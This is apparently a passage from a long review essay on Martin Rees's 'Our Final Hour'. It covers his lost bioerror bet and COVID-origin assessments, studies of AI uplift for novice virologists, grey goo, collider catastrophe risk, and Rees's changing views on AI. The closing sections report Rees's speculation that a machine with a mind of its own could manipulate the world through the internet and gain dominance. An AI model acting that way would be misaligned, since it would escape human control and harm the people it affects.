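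The substitute made the bet possible to settle, but health agencies seldom publish probabilities about the origin of a disease, so the answer was almost certain to be No whether or not the virus had leaked. A criterion based on intelligence agencies would not have helped Rees either. A separate Metaculus question, *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021), on whether most of those agencies would favour the leak explanation, also resolved No.

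### Official views of the origin since the deadline

Within weeks of the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. According to Fortune (2025), the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence without finding new evidence, and still considered both explanations plausible. In March, two German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of an accidental leak at 80–90% in 2020 (Global News, *COVID-19 likely leaked from Wuhan lab, reports say Germany’s spies assessed*, 2025). The FBI also favours a research-related origin, with moderate confidence. Rees could not have won the bet on any of these judgements, because none came from a public health agency.

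The WHO's scientific advisers, a panel of 27 experts, reached a different view in June 2025, concluding that the weight of the available evidence favoured an animal source, either bats directly or an intermediate species. A laboratory leak remained possible because China had not supplied the early genetic sequences, the details of animals on sale in Wuhan's markets or the laboratory safety records that the WHO had requested (WHO, 2025). Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026), who include 23 of the panel's members, restated this position in *COVID’s origins*.

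Anderson (2026), in *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*, sets out the evidence on each side. The earliest known cases cluster around a Wuhan market, and investigators found most traces of the virus there where vendors sold live mammals, though nobody has confirmed which animal passed it to people. Supporters of the theory that the virus leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology point to a rejected 2018 grant proposal, in which the institute was a partner, to give related viruses a feature resembling one in the pandemic virus. Nobody has shown that the institute held a close ancestor of the pandemic virus.

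The American government now treats the matter as closed. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of the pandemic. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released declassified records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci, the retired head of the American infectious diseases institute, rejects the accusation, and Anderson notes that no investigation has substantiated a link between the small American grant and the pandemic. One of the released documents, an intelligence assessment from 2020, is more cautious than the title of the release. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe for* reports that the analysts thought the Wuhan institute capable of work that could have led to a leak, but did not conclude that one had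 happened.

The published scientific evidence favours an animal origin, but not strongly enough to rule out a leak while China withholds so much data. The intelligence services may know things that scientists don't, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning. The WHO panel dismissed their assessments as speculative and political.

### What the bet reveals about Rees's judgement

Rees lost on the agreed terms, but the loss is hardly evidence against him, because he would almost certainly have lost on those terms even if the virus had leaked. The origin of the virus matters much more. Suppose that in 2002 one forecaster gave the event in the bet a 50% chance and another gave it 5%, and that you trusted them equally. If Covid-19 came from a laboratory, the probability that the first forecaster had the better estimate rises to

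0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91

If it came from an animal, the probability falls to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.34

Someone who shares Pinker's 60% estimate for a leak should take a weighted average of the two, which is about 0.68. Someone who gives a leak 10% should get about 0.40. How good Rees's forecast looks therefore depends on whether there was a leak, which perhaps nobody outside China can establish.

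A commentator in UnHerd went too far in arguing in 2021 that, if the pandemic turned out to be a bioerror, people should listen more to Rees and less to Pinker. A leak would show that Rees was right to worry about accidents, but it would have happened in a large state institute with professional staff, so we would learn little from it about fanatics with small-scale equipment. It would also have no bearing on Pinker's evidence that violence and poverty have declined.

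Other forecasters have been much less worried than Rees. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median specialist in biological risk put the chance at 3%. Both groups expected fewer than one laboratory escape that kills at least a thousand people by 2050, whereas Rees had bet on a million casualties within eighteen years. If Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, a far worse escape than the forecasters expected had already happened before the tournament began.

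### Has the ability spread to individuals?

Defending his forecast on Long Bets, Rees wrote that by 2020 there would be "thousands – even millions" of people able to cause a biological catastrophe. Thousands is plausible if it includes professionals who might cause one by accident. Rees and Pinker mention many hundreds of laboratories that study or modify dangerous pathogens. Five hundred laboratories with twenty skilled researchers each would employ 10,000 people. Any of them might make a mistake, though few could start a pandemic deliberately.

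There is much less support for casualties in the millions, or for the idea that amateurs can now engineer pathogens as professionals do. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox, which suggested that smallpox itself could be remade. That was alarming, but the team were specialists working in a proper laboratory.

The record of attacks also counts against the larger number. If millions of people had gained the power to match the worst terrorist outrages, as Rees expected, biological attacks with hundreds or thousands of deaths should have followed. The anthrax letters were sent in 2001, and no biological attack since then is known to have killed as many people. Either very few people have the ability or almost nobody who has it wants to use it. The second would be some comfort, though a tiny individual risk can still add up across many independent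 actors. Defences have also improved, as the development of Covid-19 vaccines within a year showed.

AI models could change this by giving amateurs advice that once came only from experienced colleagues. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly, while expert virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22% on questions in their own fields. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

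An AI model can answer biology questions well without making its user competent in the laboratory. The research organisation Active Site tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that represented the stages of a virology project. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial doesn't exclude a modest benefit.

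In mid-2025, then, practical skill was still a serious barrier for beginners, and Rees's prediction about individuals had not come true on the schedule he gave. The trial cannot show whether the barrier still holds, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those it tested. On the podcast Keen On America, Rees again ranked biological threats among the most dangerous technologies of the near future, because small, unmonitored laboratories could engineer a pathogen. Restrictions on what AI models will explain may slow an amateur, but they offer little protection against a mistake by a researcher who already knows how to do the work.

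## Grey goo, physics experiments and intelligent machines

Rees's chapter "Extreme Risks: A Pascalian Wager" covers disasters that he thinks are very improbable but could kill everyone. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible person should bet on God's existence even if it is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. Rees applies similar reasoning to enormous losses, which can matter even when they are very unlikely.

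Take an experiment with a 1 in 50 million chance of killing all 6 billion people alive in about 2003. The expected number of deaths is

(1 / 50,000,000) × 6,000,000,000 = 120

The figure of 120 deaths is an average over many imaginary repetitions of the experiment, which would almost certainly kill no one but could kill everyone. The average lets us compare the risk with ordinary dangers, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment it expected to kill 120 bystanders.

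The figure also excludes people not yet born. In his 2014 lecture, Rees takes up a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit: how much worse is it to kill all of humanity than to kill 90% of it? Extinction would cause only slightly more deaths, but it would also prevent all later generations. If those generations would have included a hundred times as many people as are alive now, the expected loss rises from 120 to about 12,000. This is a reason for caution, but also a weakness of the method, since assuming a large enough future population can make almost any imaginable risk look unacceptable.

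The physicists who want such an experiment get most of the benefit, while everybody on Earth shares the risk. Yetman notes that Rees wanted such experiments to go ahead only with public approval. Park, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the most important issue in the book is who should decide. He also warns that excessive caution leads to deaths. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, he argues, doctors couldn't have identified an infection until the patient developed AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse. Astronomers might now be able to deflect an asteroid that would have killed their ancestors. Park adds that someone who tries hard enough can think of a way for almost any experiment to end in disaster.

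Rees accepts much of this, and speaks of "the hidden cost of saying no". If cancelling the experiment gives up a 1 in 10 million chance of a discovery that would save a billion lives, the expected loss is 100 lives, nearly as many as the 120 at risk. The two losses still differ, because a later generation can make the discovery but nobody can reverse an extinction. Park's objection is stronger against slowing science in general than against a safety review of one unusual experiment, which may take only a few months.

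### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced the idea of grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", machines of molecular size that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If a machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and every copy at once starts on another, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, which turn one machine into

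2^36 ≈ 69 billion

Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though he added that they would run out of chemicals long before then. He worried about a machine tough enough to survive in the open and able to consume almost anything alive.

Rees thought grey goo was a remote risk, since nobody was close to building an assembler and perhaps nobody ever could. Some chemists were sure that nobody could. The University of Michigan's *The End of the World*, a reading list for computer scientists, recommends two sceptical articles of September 2001 by Richard Smalley and George Whitesides. Smalley objected that a machine placing one atom must also control the atoms around it, but that there is no room for that many "fingers" and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells build proteins without fingers.

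Park put the threat at zero. He argued that assemblers would run out of food, as bacteria do. Bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, but they haven't consumed the Earth because they can't make copies from every material and can't walk to a new food supply.

This is a good objection to any replicator that can consume only what bacteria consume. But King describes the feared machines as more omnivorous than any bacterium, and Park doesn't show that such a machine is impossible. Park's "zero" also matters for the wager, because any probability above zero produces a serious expected loss if the possible loss is large enough.

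Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, made a more careful case in 2000. He granted that omnivorous replicators could exist and asked how fast they could spread. They would need energy and the right chemical elements, their speed of travel would be limited, and taking living matter apart would give off heat. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the living world. Faster ones would give off more heat, so people could detect them sooner. He concluded that people who kept watch could detect an outbreak early enough to fight it. That is reassuring about the speed of the disaster, but early detection would help only if someone had a defence ready.

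By 2004 Drexler thought the accident he had described was easy to avoid. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory can make products with molecular precision, and even more factories, without containing anything that could survive outside. Its machinery can be fixed in place and depend on specially prepared chemicals and an external power supply. The ability to move about and eat plants would be very hard to design, and a manufacturer has no reason to add it. Phoenix and Drexler worried more that such factories would make ordinary weapons cheaply.

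Someone could still build a free-living replicator on purpose, but viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, so a person who wants a self-copying weapon doesn't need to invent one. This supports Rees's decision to rank pathogens far above nanomachines. Nobody has yet built a machine that operates in the open and reproduces itself from natural materials, although around 2012 io9 still listed grey goo among the dangers to study.

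### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000 to recreate the matter of the first microsecond after the Big Bang. In 1999, after newspapers asked whether the collider might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director commissioned a review from the physicist Robert Jaffe and three colleagues. They considered whether collisions could produce a black hole that would swallow the planet, a strangelet that would convert it into strange matter, or vacuum decay. Vacuum decay would spread outwards from the collision, although the Publishers Weekly review of Rees's book described experiments that make the universe implode.

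Jaffe and his colleagues dismissed black holes quickly, because gravity between two colliding nuclei is far too weak to form one. For vacuum decay, they could draw on *How stable is our vacuum?*, a 1983 paper by Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut that treats past cosmic-ray collisions as natural experiments.

Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly atomic nuclei, that cross space in every direction. The most energetic carry about 10^11 GeV, where one GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. Occasionally two of these collide head-on, with millions of times the energy of a proton collision in any accelerator. Hut and Rees estimated that such collisions must have happened many times within the region from which light has had time to reach us. If one had set off vacuum decay, the destruction would have reached us. The much weaker collisions in an accelerator should therefore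 be safe.

The argument has to be modified for strangelets, because a dangerous one would probably have to come from a collision between heavy nuclei, and the Earth's atmosphere consists mainly of light ones. The Moon has almost no atmosphere, so heavy cosmic-ray nuclei such as iron have been striking heavy nuclei in its surface for billions of years, and the Moon has survived.

The Moon's survival is strong evidence that colliders are safe only if at least some strangelets made by cosmic rays would survive being slowed down in lunar rock. A cosmic ray hits a Moon that is effectively stationary, so any strangelet it made would fly on at nearly the speed of light and might break up against the rock before it could do any harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and settle into the Earth.

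Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz closed the loophole in 1999 by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Some of these would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. The three physicists used this to derive an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk of a catastrophe at RHIC.

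The Brookhaven reviewers also had theoretical reasons for confidence. A disaster could happen only if large strangelets were stable, smaller ones lasted long enough to grow, they carried a negative charge that attracted ordinary nuclei, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and his colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They knew of no plausible reason to expect the negative charge, and had even less reason to expect such a hot collision to produce such large, cool lumps.

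### How small a risk is small enough?

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected that the limits from astronomy were much less reassuring than they sounded. A limit of 1 in 50 million allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that the standards used for radiation would require a risk of catastrophe below about 10^-15 a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

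These are upper limits, not estimates. Jaffe and his colleagues believed that theory excluded a catastrophe, and Kent acknowledged that their case did not depend only on the astronomical limits. His criticism holds against anyone who offered those limits as sufficient on their own, as he says the Brookhaven reviewers also did at first.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified another flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody outlives a catastrophe of this kind. They used the Earth's age instead. If natural events often destroyed habitable worlds, most observers should find themselves early in cosmic history, on planets that formed before ours. From the Earth's rather late formation, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Accelerators add few collisions to those in nature, so Tegmark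 and Bostrom put the risk from existing machines below 10^-12 a year.

| Figure | Probability | Expected deaths among 6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Limit from exploding stars | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Limit from the Earth's age | 1 in a trillion a year | 0.006 a year |
| Standard based on asteroid impacts | 1 in 10 million | 600 |
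| Stricter standards suggested by Rees | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | 6 to 0.006 |
| Kent's standard | 1 in 10^15 a year | 0.000006 a year |

Rees wrote that some people would accept a risk about equal to the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth in the next year. He thought the public might reasonably ask for much better odds, but doubted that anyone could guarantee them. On the physicist Sean Carroll's site, Preposterous Universe, Rees asked Carroll whether he would tell a committee that the chance he was wrong was below one in a billion. Carroll said yes, and Rees answered that the main risk was that the theory itself was wrong.

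A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is then about

10^-9 + (10^-4 × 10^-3) ≈ 10^-7

or 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure. A second argument that is just as reliable and shares none of the first one's assumptions would bring the total back to almost exactly one in a billion. So it is worth having the theory of strangelets, the Moon and the exploding stars all on the same side, although these arguments are only partly independent.

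The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised the question of black holes again, because some theories with extra dimensions make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Its safety reviewers reported in 2008 that any microscopic black hole should evaporate at once, but they also considered what would happen if it didn't. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs about 10^8 GeV to match the LHC's design energy, and enough such rays have struck the Earth to equal roughly 100,000 complete LHC research programmes.

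The objection about slow-moving products applies here too, since a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass through the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop one. Black holes that could destroy the Earth in any period that matters to us would have consumed these stars long ago, yet astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds. This evidence also avoids most of Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, because we would still be here if a distant white dwarf had disappeared.

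RHIC ran for about a quarter of a century, and the LHC has been colliding particles since 2009. The absence of a disaster adds little evidence that the experiments are safe. Even with an 11% risk every year, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through 25 years, and nobody would be left to record a failure. The measurements are stronger evidence. RHIC's results fitted the picture of very hot matter that breaks up into small particles, which makes large strangelets even less likely, and the LHC has found no microscopic black holes.

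Rees continued to discuss collider risks in his 2018 book *On the Future*. *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe* (Powell, 2018) makes him sound more frightened than he was. Rees had helped to provide reassurance about these risks 35 years earlier. He thought physicists were right to answer the safety question before running the experiment, and his remaining worry was about conditions that nature has never produced.

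### Intelligent machines in the book

Rees discusses artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly in "Technology Shock", a sixteen-page chapter that also deals with changes to human beings themselves. He opens the chapter with the remark that a superintelligent machine "could be the last invention humans ever make". The idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on, leaving people with nothing more to invent.

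By 2003 other writers had turned this into forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to overtake us by the middle of the century. Joy's 2000 essay, whose proposal to give up some research Rees rejects, was largely a response to Kurzweil and Moravec. Joy feared that intelligent robots, like nanomachines and engineered organisms, might reproduce themselves.

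Rees treats intelligent machines both as a danger and as possible successors. In the prologue he mentions superintelligent computers together with runaway nanomachines, and writes that the computers may "one day" threaten us. A few pages later he imagines life spreading from the Earth through the Galaxy, perhaps in the form of machines. When he warns that technology could destroy our "posthuman future", he counts such descendants among the things worth saving.

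Rees had fair reasons to rank the danger from superintelligent machines low. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Even in 2014, Rees wrote that no robot could recognise and move the pieces on a real board as well as a child. A rogue superintelligence also depended on discoveries that nobody knew how to make, whereas engineering a virus required only an extension of existing biology.

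Reviewers paid little attention to intelligent machines. Turney named super-intelligent robots among the main technological threats, but Walker put a machine takeover last in his list, introduced by the word "even". King and Publishers Weekly described the nanomachines but did not mention AI. In November 2026, by contrast, Yetman wrote that the rise of AI had kept many of the book's concerns relevant.

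### Rees's later view of AI

Rees came to take AI more seriously without moving it to the top of his list. In 2014 he asked whether robots would stay docile, and suggested that a machine with a mind of its own could manipulate the world through the internet. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argued that experts largely agreed that machines would overtake us but disagreed about how fast. That December, in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, Rees (2015) thought it likely that machines would "gain dominance on Earth", because chemistry limits the size and speed of a living brain but not of a computer. This might take decades or centuries. In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, he still ranked bioerror and bioterror as the highest risks for the next 10 to 20 years. In a lecture at Bath about two years later, he was impressed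 by programs that had taught themselves Go and poker, and pointed out that their designers did not know how the programs reached their decisions.

He has kept to much the same view since. On Keen On America, in an episode recorded after Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize, Rees was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover and worried more that a failure of electricity and internet networks could bring society down within two or three days. The two dangers are connected, since in 2014 he had described the internet as the route by which an AI could take control. According to Faggella, in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds and would think wasting that future a greater tragedy than losing our species. Whether it would be a tragedy for machines to replace us depends largely on whether they have any inner life, which Rees had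 earlier described as an open question among philosophers.

AI now writes software and proves theorems at a level that seemed far off when Rees gave those timescales. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reports that mathematicians alarmed by the pace of development appealed in September 2026 to the Royal Society, which Rees led from 2005 to 2010.
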